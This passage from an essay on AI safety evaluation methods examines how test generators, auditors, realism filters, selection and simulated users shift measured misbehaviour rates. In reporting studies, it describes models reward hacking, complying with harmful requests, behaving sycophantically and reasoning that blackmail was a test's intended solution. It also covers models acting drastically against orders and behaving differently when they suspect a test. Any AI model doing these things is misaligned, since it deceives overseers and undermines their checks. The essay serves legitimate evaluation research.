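The similar pattern doesn't show that the variants are equivalent, because their scores combine the noise seen in reruns with any real differences in difficulty. Subtracting the variance across reruns from the variance across variants leaves the variance between the variants' true averages. If scores on the 10-point scale have a standard deviation of 2 points across reruns of a scenario and 2.5 across its variants, the variants' true averages have a standard deviation of √(2.5² − 2²), or 1.5 points. Gupta and colleagues chart the two spreads side by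 side but don't separate rerun noise from real differences, and ten families are too few for a precise estimate. They acknowledge that Bloom isn't suited to tests that must change exactly one word between cases.

A rule-based program can control the items it generates more tightly. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) generates logic problems that test whether a model changes its conclusion when new evidence undermines it. A program builds a chain of rules, fills it with nonsense words such as "Kitylu" and reveals new facts one at a time. After each fact, the model must answer whether the conclusion still holds. The program calculates the correct answer, so the test needs no judge. The results concern reasoning, and a program can't calculate the right reply to someone in a manic episode. But the experiment shows how consistent generated suites can be when fixed rules control their structure.

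Sadhu and colleagues used 20 random seeds to generate 20 suites for each of two tasks, with 30 conversations per suite, and tested eight models. One task used general rules with exceptions. In the other, called linear inheritance, properties passed down a chain of categories unless something blocked them. The researchers report an intraclass correlation coefficient of 0.949, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.938 to 0.963. Roughly, this coefficient is

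ICC = *σ*²(between)/(*σ*²(between) + *σ*²(within)).

Here, *σ*²(between) is the variance between the true averages of the 16 combinations of model and task, and *σ*²(within) is the variance from suite to suite for a single combination. A coefficient of 1 would mean that each combination got the same score on every suite.

The coefficient is high partly because the models differed widely. Average accuracy ranged from 47% for Gemma-4-E4B on one task to 93% for Gemma-4-31B on the other. The published averages give a standard deviation of 14.2 points between combinations and 3.3 points between suites, and 14.2²/(14.2² + 3.3²) is 0.949. But the six best models on linear inheritance all scored between 87% and 93%. Their standard deviation between suites was similar, at 3.2 points, but only 2.2 points between models, so the coefficient for these six is 0.31.

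| Scores included | Standard deviation between averages | Standard deviation between suites | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 combinations of model and task | 14.2 points | 3.3 points | 0.95 |
| Six best models on linear inheritance | 2.2 points | 3.2 points | 0.31 |

The suites are about equally consistent in both rows. The 0.949 figure would mislead a researcher choosing between two of the six best models, so evaluators should also report the standard deviation between suites in points.

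The variation between suites is close to what random sampling would produce. Assuming the 20 suites had conversations as long as those in the main dataset, the standard deviations average about a fifth larger than they would if every question were independent. Some excess is expected because questions in the same conversation share facts. Sadhu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the suites for any model and task. This is good evidence that the suites are random samples from one population, but it doesn't mean that individual problems are equally hard.

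### Checks an evaluator can run

The 2024 researchers proposed limit testing to find items that can't distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one. They gave GPT-4o mini the definition of a behaviour and asked it to answer as well as possible, then as badly as possible. If its answer to a question didn't change, they revised or discarded the question. Many of these questions were also confusing or mislabelled. An evaluator could test a Bloom scenario the same way, using system prompts that tell a model to show the behaviour or avoid it.

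A failed limit test doesn't always mean the item is bad, because some models refuse to give the worst answer and others may not understand the behaviour well enough to produce it. On some datasets, better prompts widened the range of answers by up to 35 percentage points. An item can also pass the test and still be much harder than the other items in the suite.

An evaluator can compare the difficulty of whole suites by running each one on a few fixed reference models, ideally with low, middling and high failure rates. The evaluator should decide in advance how much difference is acceptable, because when suites are small, failing to find a significant difference is only weak evidence that they are equally difficult. If a reference model's failure rate is about 30%, two suites of 100 independent scenarios give a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±13 points for the difference. Narrowing it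 to ±5 points takes about 650 scenarios in each suite.

Reference models can't show whether the same items will be hard for a new target. Exam boards use the term differential item functioning when an item is harder for one group than for another of equal ability. For example, a new model might recognise an invented company as a sign of a test and behave well in scenarios that older models fail.

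Shared anchor items help evaluators compare models that were tested on different suites when the older model can no longer be run. Suppose model A fails 30% of the new scenarios in its suite and model B fails 20% of the new scenarios in another. Both suites also contain the same 40 anchor scenarios, and each model fails 25% of them. The 10-point gap then probably comes from the suites. But if each model runs each anchor only once, the standard error of the difference on the anchors can be almost 10 points. Running each anchor ten times per model reduces it to about 3 points. Anchors also have to resemble the other scenarios closely enough to represent them, and because evaluators reuse them, they can leak into training data.

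Software can look for near-copies by comparing wording or embeddings. Near-copies make a suite less informative than its size suggests, so an evaluator should at least count them. But similar wording is a poor guide to whether items measure the same thing. In *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026), two standard measures, BLEU (which counts shared word sequences) and cosine similarity, tended to put most test items in a single group. A language model's similarity ratings produced more useful groups, in which the items were about equally good at telling test takers apart.

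Coverage is harder to measure. The 2024 researchers tried a score based on how evenly a dataset's embeddings vary in different directions. If *pᵢ* is the share of the variance in direction *i*, and there are *d* directions, the score is

−(Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*)/log *d*.

One measure of diversity is 1 if the variance of the items' embeddings is spread evenly across directions and 0 if it all lies in one direction. The regenerated datasets scored 1% lower than the originals on this measure on average, but 2.9% higher on another, based on the volume the embeddings occupy. The researchers weren't confident in either measure. A suite could score well with 100 shutdown scenarios set in 100 different industries, even if the target model never had the access it would need to resist shutdown. To find gaps like that, someone has to list the situations that matter before reading the suite, then count how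 many scenarios cover each one.

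## How the choice of generator and settings moves the score

Two models given the same description of a behaviour may write different scenarios, play the user differently and differ in how hard they press the target. The generator is therefore part of the test, along with its instructions, the material it can consult and any rule for discarding items. Running more rollouts makes the measured rate more precise, but only for that generator and those settings.

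### The model that writes and the model that talks

Gupta and colleagues had four models write political questions for Bloom from the same specification, which used OpenAI's definition of political bias. Another model then sorted the questions by type, topic and political slant. The topics were similar, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 wrote mostly opinion questions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 wrote mostly policy questions. Almost all of GPT-5's questions were neutral. Grok 4 wrote far more questions with a Democratic slant than the others, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative slant.

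A target that goes along with a user's politics would probably look more biased on Grok 4's questions than on GPT-5's. The experiment compared only the questions, so it doesn't show how much a bias score would change. It did show that none of the four models wrote many cultural questions, although the specification included them. Comparing the generators with one another would not have revealed this gap, because all four shared it.

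In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues kept the scenarios fixed and changed the model that plays the user. They tested three of the odd habits they had given to models through system prompts, with four models taking turns as the user in the same 50 scenarios for each habit. Claude Opus 4.1 judged every conversation. One habit, "increasing pep", makes a model more and more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. When GPT-5 played the user, the altered model scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary one on the 10-point scale. With the other three models, the gap was about 6 points. An evaluator who had used only GPT-5 would have concluded that the habit was weak.

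Claude Opus 4.1 produced the widest gaps overall, but it had also written the scenarios and graded the results, which may have widened the gaps. Gupta and colleagues had the impression that GPT-5 is better for simulating complicated technical environments. The best generator may therefore depend on the behaviour being tested, and evaluators can't assume that one will suit every test.

### Instructions, examples and reasoning effort

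Small changes to the request also altered the political questions. When the generator could search the web and its instructions pointed it to the websites of the two main US parties, it wrote mostly neutral questions about policy. When the request included two charged examples, one from each side, the questions became more charged in both directions.

Examples can also change the form of the test. To measure self-preferential bias, Gupta and colleagues asked targets to pick the best of several items. Without examples, Claude Opus 4.1 tended to write scenarios with a loose link to the target, such as three anonymous research abstracts, one of which described a training method like Claude's. The examples were more direct and labelled one item as the target's own work. A single example raised the measured bias, and further examples added little. Both formats are reasonable tests of self-preference,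 but the rates they produce are not comparable.

The evidence on reasoning effort is mixed. Gupta and colleagues write in their main text that it made no meaningful difference to the political scenarios, but they report in their appendix that switching off extended thinking gave the most even political balance of any configuration they tried. That change matters in a test of political bias. In the self-preference experiments, the evaluator's reasoning effort also affected the ranking of the models more than the number of examples or turns did.

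The target's reasoning setting can also change the score. Claude Sonnet 4 showed less self-preferential bias when it could reason for longer, mainly because it more often identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry.

### Conversation length

Some behaviours need tests with many turns, because an agent can't, for example, carry out a long sabotage plan in one reply. Extra turns tended to lower the rate of self-preference, because the target had a chance to take back a biased first answer. In a separate set of runs on Claude Sonnet 4, the scores levelled off after two turns.

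Conversations may also be shorter than the maximum length. In 45% of runs with a limit of 25 turns, the generator stopped early because it judged that the behaviour had already appeared. This rule affects the score because, if the generator stops at the first biased answer, the target can't correct itself, while a target that answers fairly at first has up to 24 more turns in which it could give a biased answer.

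### Giving the auditor something to read

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested how extra reading material affects a Petri auditor. The auditor tested coding agents for three behaviors: reward hacking, where the agent makes a project's checks report success without doing the work; harmful compliance, where it builds something harmful because the request looks like part of a legitimate job; and sycophancy, where it endorses a code change with a real defect when the auditor presses it to.

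Two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, each tested two targets, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.5. In some audits, the auditor got no extra material. In others, it could browse pgspot, an open-source program that checks database scripts for security problems. In a third group, it could read transcripts of the target's own runs on a published benchmark for a similar behaviour. Each combination had 20 rollouts, and each audit could last up to 60 turns. Three other models scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

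These are the average scores for reward hacking:

| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

When Grok 4.5 audited a copy of itself, the target scored 1.3, 4.8 or 9.1 on average, depending on what extra material, if any, the auditor was given. The 95% confidence intervals for these averages don't overlap, and running more audits would only narrow the intervals. Scores also varied with the choice of auditor. Without extra material, both targets scored 1.7 when GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, but 3.9 and 4.8 when Grok 4.5 was.

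The codebase clearly lowered the score in the two pairs with Grok 4.5 as auditor. In the other two pairs, scores started too close to the minimum of 1 to tell whether it had any effect. Pooling all four pairs, Slater and colleagues estimated that the codebase multiplied the odds of scoring above any given level by 0.28, and the transcripts by 24.7.

The auditor received the transcripts together with the abstract of the paper behind the benchmark. The abstract describes coding tasks whose tests contradict their written specification, so that an agent can pass only by cheating. Slater and colleagues ran another 20 audits per pair with the abstract but no transcripts, and most of the rise remained. The auditor had apparently learned how to design tasks that invite cheating, and much less about the particular target's weak points. The transcripts did seem to add a little, mainly when Grok 4.5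 was the target.

Slater and colleagues also tried five reward-hacking instructions from *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026). This time the transcripts and abstract made no difference, probably because the instructions already told the auditor to set a task with an impossible test, so the abstract added little. That paper's own collection of codebases and other real material lowered the scores in three of the four pairs. When the researchers switched to that paper's yes/no grading, neither resource had a significant effect, which they attribute to the coarser scale.

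Neither resource had a consistent effect on harmful compliance or sycophancy. For example, with GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's sycophancy score from 5.7 to 4.1 but raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0. Slater and colleagues did not correct for the number of such comparisons, so each one is weaker evidence than the reward-hacking result.

Slater and colleagues suggest that a codebase may reduce cheating because it ties the auditor to a setting where cheating is hard to provoke, or because targets cheat less when a project looks real. The second explanation partly fits the judges' realism ratings, which rose from 6.8 to 8.3 and from 6.3 to 7.5 in the two pairs where the reward-hacking score fell. But when GPT-5.6 Sol had transcripts to read, Grok 4.5 scored 6.1 for reward hacking in audits that the judges rated 7.9 for realism, so realism alone doesn't prevent cheating.

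Kissane and colleagues had found no such trade-off. They gave a Claude Sonnet 4.5 auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, and measured the realism win rate, which is how often a judge shown one audit and one real session picks the audit as the real one. The win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, while the rate at which the target, also Claude Sonnet 4.5, hacked its tests didn't change significantly. The models, material and grading all differed from those in Slater and colleagues' main experiment, so both results could be right.

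Slater and colleagues recommend piloting a Petri study with several auditors. Another option is to give Petri a blueprint of the simulated environment, so the auditor has less to invent. According to *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints*, this made audits of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview more realistic and significantly more consistent.

### Making the test look real

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates awareness that comes from the environment from awareness that comes from the task. A tool that returns inconsistent results is a clue in the environment, and an evaluator can usually fix it. If the task gives an AI sole control over its own shutdown, the task itself is the clue, and removing that control would change what the test measures.

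For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to remove the first kind of clue by adding a realism filter, a model that checks each of the auditor's messages before the target receives it and sends it back for rewriting if something looks implausible. Anthropic also revised the seed instructions by hand. The new versions had specific names and places, no longer stated that nobody was watching, and introduced opportunities to misbehave later and more subtly.

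Anthropic tested the changes on ten targets. On Claude models, evaluation awareness fell by a median of 21.7% with the new instructions, 37.2% with the filter and 47.3% with both. These are relative falls, so a 47.3% fall would lower an awareness score of 0.30 to about 0.16.

Most targets showed about as much misaligned behaviour as before, but several scored lower on unprompted initiative, which covers drastic actions that nobody requested. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic thought the likely reason was that the opportunities now came later, among mundane material, and some targets missed or ignored them. For example, if an auditor hides evidence of fraud in the fortieth email of an inbox, a target that stops reading at the thirtieth can't send the evidence to a regulator, so its initiative score falls even though it is no more restrained than before.

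The fall in awareness isn't evidence of safer behaviour either, because the target models stayed the same and only the disguise of the tests changed. The measure also covers only suspicions that a model puts into words. Anthropic expected its changes to have reduced unspoken suspicion too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, went further by using a copy of the target as a critic. Before each turn, the auditor drafts four messages. The copy criticises them, the auditor revises them twice, and the copy picks the one that looks most like real use. Over 149 instructions, this raised the realism win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. An audit that a judge couldn't tell from a real session would win about half the time, so these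 audits were still easy to spot.

In the realistic audits, the overall score for concerning behaviour rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced the difference to the kind of misbehaviour each target was prone to. GPT-5.5's score in the ordinary audits came largely from drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator when it had proof of wrongdoing, had been bluntly ordered to drop the matter and had nobody to consult. The realistic audits did not combine those pressures. They were gentler and more gradual, and more often hid harm inside routine work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to go along with this, sometimes after flagging the problem in its reasoning.

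Here the change to the generator raised some targets' scores and lowered others', although evaluators often assume that such a change shifts every target's score in the same direction by a similar amount, leaving comparisons between targets valid. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) similarly identifies the auditor in its own tool, SimpleAudit, as the main source of variance that doesn't cancel out when targets are compared.

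Making the audits more realistic also made them follow their instructions less closely. For GPT-5.5, a judge's average rating of how closely they did so fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale of 0 to 1. The rating recovered when Claude Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 as critic in a small experiment with ten audits per condition. GPT-5.5 had taken the purpose of the test into account in only about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5's concerning score still fell in the audits that followed their instructions, so failure to follow instructions doesn't explain the whole drop.

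More realistic wording doesn't make a test convincing if the plot is suspicious. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little* describes a tool that made an auditor's individual messages harder to distinguish from real ones but didn't make long sycophancy audits more realistic as a whole. The structure of the story and the harmful scenario still made them recognizable as tests. Kissane and colleagues found the same limit in a scenario about resisting shutdown. Adding only real prompts and codebases left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the instruction raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%.

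### How awareness changes a score

Suppose a target recognises a share *a* of the rollouts as tests. If it misbehaves at rate *r*₁ when it recognises the test and *r*₀ when it doesn't, then

measured rate = *a* × *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *r*₀.

Suppose a target model misbehaves in 2% of the rollouts it recognises as tests and in 20% of the others. If it recognises 40% of all rollouts, its measured misbehaviour rate is 12.8%. A more realistic generator that halves the share it recognises raises the rate to 16.4%, although the model hasn't changed. Two evaluators could report these two figures for the same model, and both would be lower than the 20% rate at which it misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

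In that example the target behaves better when it notices the test, so the measured rate is a lower limit on the 20%. Google DeepMind's *Models may behave worse when eval aware* gives evidence that models don't always behave better when they notice a test. In three public tests, Gemini's reasoning sometimes clearly treated the scenario as artificial, and in those cases it behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall. It misbehaved less when it thought the scenario was a trap or a safety test, and more when it thought the scenario was a puzzle or a role-play. In a blackmail test, for example, it sometimes reasoned that blackmail was the intended solution.

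Google DeepMind doesn't claim that these beliefs caused the behaviour. If they did cause it, *r*₁ could be higher than *r*₀, and making the test more realistic would lower the score. An evaluator who doesn't know whether awareness raises or lowers the target's rate of the behaviour can't treat the measured rate as a minimum or a maximum for the rate in real use.

Models' suspicion that they are being tested already limits what evaluators will conclude. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often said it was in a test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced such suspicions significantly more than earlier models did, though Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour so far.

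### How selection changes the estimand

Petri's average scores can change a lot when its library of instructions changes, and Anthropic calls their absolute level largely arbitrary. The 2.0 release added 70 instructions, bringing the total to 181. If none of the new instructions could elicit a certain behaviour, so that targets scored zero on all of them, the average for that behaviour would fall by 39% without any change in the models. A realism filter can also lower the average, even if the library stays the same, because a target scores zero when it doesn't notice the opportunity for the behaviour.

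Some generators choose items precisely because models fail them. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, had GPT-4 search for kinds of harmful request that models don't refuse. The search has four steps:

1. GPT-4 proposes ten topics, such as cryptocurrency scams, and the researchers remove any that aren't harmful.
2. It writes ten requests for each remaining topic, and a model answers them.
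3. GPT-4 sees how often the model refused on each topic and proposes ten more, aiming for fewer refusals. The search runs for ten rounds.
4. The program picks the topic with the highest attack success rate and writes a larger set of requests about it.

The attack success rate was 38% for AutoBencher's requests, compared with 28% for HarmBench and 8% for XSTest, two existing safety sets. The 38% is useful evidence of weak spots. For instance, all the models except Claude 3 failed on requests that disguised a plan for a disaster as a question about a past one. But the search selected topics on which models were likely to fail, so the 38% isn't an estimate of the rate on harmful requests in general.

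In AutoBencher's tests of knowledge, letting GPT-4 see the results of earlier rounds made the questions much harder. The best model got about 10% of human-written history questions wrong. It got 26% wrong when GPT-4 proposed topics without seeing earlier results, and 44% wrong with the full search, which used those results.

Searching for the topic where models fail most can also overstate the failure rate by chance. Suppose models fail on 20% of the requests in each of 100 topics, and the search tries ten requests per topic. The topic that looks worst will show a failure rate of about 55% on average. AutoBencher's last step limits this error by testing models on new requests from the chosen topic, where the expected failure rate is 20%. If an evaluator reports the score from the search itself, the failure rate will tend to be too high.

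Petri can select in a similar way when its auditor rewinds. Ahlqvist and colleagues let the auditor use 235 turns across several branches of a conversation, instead of the usual 30. The typical audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had eight branches. For all three targets they tested, the worst branch scored higher for concerning behaviour than an ordinary single-branch audit. This is expected, because the worst-branch score is the maximum over several branches. It shows whether the auditor could find a failure, not how often an ordinary conversation contains one.

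Discarding rollouts after they are run can also change the score. In one Bloom experiment on self-preferential bias, Gupta and colleagues discarded rollouts that the judge had scored 7 or higher for lack of realism, invalidity or evaluation awareness. The elicitation rate rose slightly because the discarded rollouts showed the behaviour less often. For example, suppose 45 of 150 rollouts show a behaviour, a rate of 30%. Removing 30 rollouts, only three of which show it, would raise the rate to 42 out of 120, or 35%.

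Removing a broken scenario is sensible because it was a poor test to begin with. Removing scenarios in which the target suspects it is being tested makes scores harder to compare, because that suspicion depends partly on the target. If one target voices suspicion in 40 scenarios and another in five, the two end up being scored on different sets of scenarios. The first target's score then covers only the scenarios that did not make it suspicious, which may be easier or harder than the rest. An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by deciding which scenarios to remove before running any target, and by reporting the score with and without the removed scenarios.

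Blocked requests and refusals can remove items from a test without anyone planning it. In Slater and colleagues' harmful-compliance test, the provider of GPT-5.6 Sol blocked the auditor's requests as a possible cybersecurity risk, but only when the auditor had no codebase. The researchers had to leave that auditor out of the analysis for this behaviour. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' study, judges sometimes refused to score a transcript. Whenever that happened under one method, the researchers dropped the same instruction, for that judge and target, from every method they were comparing. This kept the comparison fair, but the averages no longer covered the instructions most likely to trigger refusals.

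## Persona questionnaires and simulated users

In Gupta and colleagues' "increasing pep" experiment, changing the model that played the user almost erased the habit they were measuring. The character that model plays can also affect the results. Evaluators call a description of this character a persona, and it might include an age, a job, a mood and a writing style. But people use "persona eval" for three kinds of test, and only one involves a simulated user.

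In a disposition questionnaire, the target answers questions about itself, without being assigned a character. Perez and colleagues' model-written questions about power-seeking are an example. The score is the share of answers that match the trait, and the estimand is that share across all the questions the generator would write about the trait. Readers often take the score as an estimate of what the target would do, which is a much larger claim.

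Role-play tests assign the target a persona and check how well it stays in character. They are meant to estimate the average quality of its performance over a population of characters and situations. A high score means the target plays characters well, which could be a drawback if someone asks it to play a deceptive one.

Simulated-user tests give the persona to the model that plays the user, as Bloom and Petri do. They aim to estimate how often the model being tested misbehaves with a defined population of users, so the evaluator has to say who those users are.

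### Scoring a performance

*PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) automated the role-play test. For each persona, a model picks suitable settings from a list of 150, such as a farm for a cowboy. It then writes questions for five tasks. The target has to choose an action, justify an action, talk as the character would, answer direct questions about the character's attributes, and respond to provocation without becoming toxic.

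For each persona and question, a model writes an example answer for every score from 1 to 5. Two judge models then score the target's reply against these examples and a written rubric. The PersonaScore is the average across judges and tasks.

The published set has 10,000 questions, 50 for each of 200 personas. Samuel and colleagues tested ten models, and GPT-4.1 got exactly the same PersonaScore as LLaMA-3-8B, an older and less capable model. Claude 3 Haiku often resisted playing its assigned persona. Such refusals count against a model, although an evaluator worried about harmful role-play might welcome some of them.

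GPT-3.5 averaged 4.70 when asked directly about its character's attributes but 3.63 for talking like the character. The two tasks have different rubrics, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a model can describe a persona better than it can play one.

Developers have also changed the test when reusing it. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) gives results for 50 of the 200 personas, and *PsyAgent* (2026) replaces the two judges with a single grading model. PersonaGym scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

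### Stable answers, fading behaviour

Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, measured what models said about themselves and how they came across. They gave seven models personas with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, or no persona at all. The model described a typical workday and filled in a 12-item ADHD questionnaire about itself. Three judge models, which couldn't see the assigned persona, rated the description on the observer version of the same questionnaire. The researchers wrote each persona in three ways and ran every combination of model, persona and wording 50 times. These are the average scores, out of 36:

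| Assigned persona | Self-report | Judges' rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 2.2 |
| Low ADHD | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Moderate ADHD | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| High ADHD | 29.0 | 20.0 |

The assigned persona accounted for 92% of the variance in self-reports. That share is high partly because the personas ranged from almost no symptoms to severe ones, just as the wide gaps between models raised the correlation in DERELAB.

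In a second experiment, the models talked for 18 turns with a partner who asked neutral questions. The high-ADHD personas' self-ratings barely changed, from 28.2 at turn 6 to 28.4 at turn 18, while the judges' ratings fell from 17.5 to 14.0. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues note that the conversation may have drifted away from topics that reveal ADHD, or that judges may read longer transcripts differently. If the personas did fade, a simulated user who starts a long safety test in crisis may have calmed down by the time the target's reply matters most.

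Stable self-reports can also be wrong. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) based personas on five published cases, each with the patient's score on a standard questionnaire that runs from 0 to 6. Six models played each patient, usually 50 times per condition. For 30% of question-condition combinations, the model gave the same answer in every run. Yet all six models overstated the severity, by 0.7 to 1.8 points on average. The mildest patient had scored 2.64, but the models playing that patient averaged between 4.08 and 5.37.

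In this study, the choice of model accounted for 49% of the variance and the choice of patient for only 14%. An evaluator who wants a mildly distressed user may get a severely distressed one, and rerunning the test won't reveal the mistake.

A persona's results can also change with the evaluator's settings. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, gave 41 personas to five small open models and had them answer about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. They tried 48 combinations of persona wording, question format and temperature. Question format affected the results more than temperature did. The best and worst personas differed between a stable combination and an unstable one.

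For the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy differed between two settings by only 1.6 points on average. But of the questions a persona answered correctly in at least one setting, it answered only 47% correctly in all 48. This is a strict criterion, since one wrong answer in 48 is enough to fail a question. The questions tested knowledge and reasoning, so the size of the effect may differ in safety tests. Still, a claim that a model treats one kind of user worst needs checking under more than one prompt format.

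*Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) reports that models keep to an assigned persona more consistently in structured tasks, so results from questionnaires may look more reassuring than results from open conversation.

In *PICON*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) interrogated role-playing agents. They asked about age, work and family, followed up with 40 questions that built on earlier answers, checked factual claims on the web, and then repeated the opening questions. None of the eight groups of agents matched 63 real people on the combined measure of consistency, although each group contained only ten personas. In one illustration, an agent gives two different birth years. A simulated user that did this might also let the target detect the test.

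### Why a questionnaire may not predict behaviour

A persona questionnaire doesn't test whether a model will behave like its assigned persona over a long conversation. The model can answer "Do you lose things?" from its instructions, but to behave like someone who loses things, it has to make many small choices throughout the conversation.

Disposition questionnaires have a similar problem, even though they involve no persona. A model asked whether it would accept being shut down gives the kind of answer its training favours for that question. Training may have affected its behaviour differently when it is working as an agent, halfway through a job with access to email and a deadline to meet.

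In Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' study, the closest evidence on whether self-reports predict behaviour comes from the models with no persona. Their questionnaire answers indicated moderate ADHD symptoms, but the workday descriptions they generated showed almost none. This is limited evidence, because a chatbot has no workday to describe, and a score of 14.7 out of 36 could come from choosing answers near the middle of the scale. People's reports of their own ADHD symptoms also agree only moderately with what others observe. Asking the same questions another 50 times would only measure the self-report more precisely. To find out whether it predicts behaviour, an evaluator has to put the same models in situations where they can act and check whether those with worse answers also behave worse.

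### Simulated customers and real ones

The best comparisons between simulated and real users come from tests of customer-service agents. In τ-bench, a user asks an agent to change an order or book a flight, and a program checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Across 115 shopping tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

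Each figure is an average of three runs, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The difference is probably not all noise, but comparing the highest of four results with the lowest exaggerates it. Seshadri and colleagues also caution that newer models' training data may have included the tasks.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The levels were based on how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. With American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had always failed in simulation, but in only 39.0% of attempts at tasks it had completed 60% of the time in simulation.

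The improvement on the hardest tasks may be partly regression to the mean, because an agent that fails five times out of five can still succeed on the sixth try. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain that way, though it is based on three tasks.

The success rate also varied with who the customer was, a difference that a score from a single simulated customer can't show. The rate was 50.6% with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were not statistically significant.

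*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks, using GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

The simulated customers were more cooperative and more alike than people were. They tended to provide every detail at the start, while people often gave only part of the information. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. People were also more likely to make accusations when something went wrong.

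The agent did worse, however, with four models specially trained to imitate users or people than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues think these models were bad at following the task instructions. Because simulation can raise or lower the agent's score, an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points. The researchers also tried telling GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study. This improved some features, but the model's overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

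The people in both studies were also playing roles, since they followed instructions about what to buy or return. Real customers might differ from the simulators even more than these participants did.

A simulated user who is too agreeable could make the target of a safety test look better than it is. For example, if the user drops a delusion as soon as the target questions it, the test doesn't show whether the target would give in to someone who persisted.

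Averages can hide some effects of the simulator. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found that changing the simulated customer's language made no clear difference to overall success but changed one agent's breakdown rate by a factor of two to ten. This effect reversed in a second set of tasks, so it isn't a general rule about languages. For safety tests, though, a change in the number of breakdowns may matter more than a change in average success.

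Simulators are also hard to check. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten faults in simulated users, such as pursuing the wrong goal or approving broken work. Three existing sets of checks each caught only five or six. The researchers' own checks caught all ten, but the researchers had also designed the faults.

### When changing the simulator matters less

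*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller effect. Its 516 tasks require an agent to ask the user for missing information while working with simulated apps. The agent scored 39.2% with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user, 44.5% with GPT-5 and 41.8% with GPT-5.5.

Chen and colleagues call the simulator stable because the standard deviation of these scores is only 2.2 points. The same calculation for Seshadri and colleagues' four simulators gives 3.5 points. The effect is smaller in AppWorld-UL, but the highest and lowest scores still differ by 5.3 points, some of which may be noise from rerunning the agent.

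The effect is likely smaller because the AppWorld-UL user has less freedom. It receives a short list of questions and answers, such as which of two notes to attach to an email. If the user model decides that the agent's question is on the list, it gives the answer in its own words. Otherwise, it deflects, for example by telling the agent to decide. In τ-bench, the simulated customer also chooses when to reveal information and when to end the conversation, so the customer's habits have more chances to affect the result.

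But the two experiments differ in other ways. AppWorld-UL used a stronger agent and different tasks, and its three user models all came from OpenAI, while Seshadri and colleagues used models from three companies. Running the same agent on the same tasks with both kinds of user would show how much the restriction matters.

For safety tests, restricting the simulated user could improve reliability but reduce validity. A list of answers works for simulating someone choosing an email attachment, but less well for someone in a manic episode, because the target also has to handle how that person argues and persists. An evaluator could instead fix the facts and the order in which they are revealed, and leave the wording to the model playing the user.

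### Safety tests that vary the user

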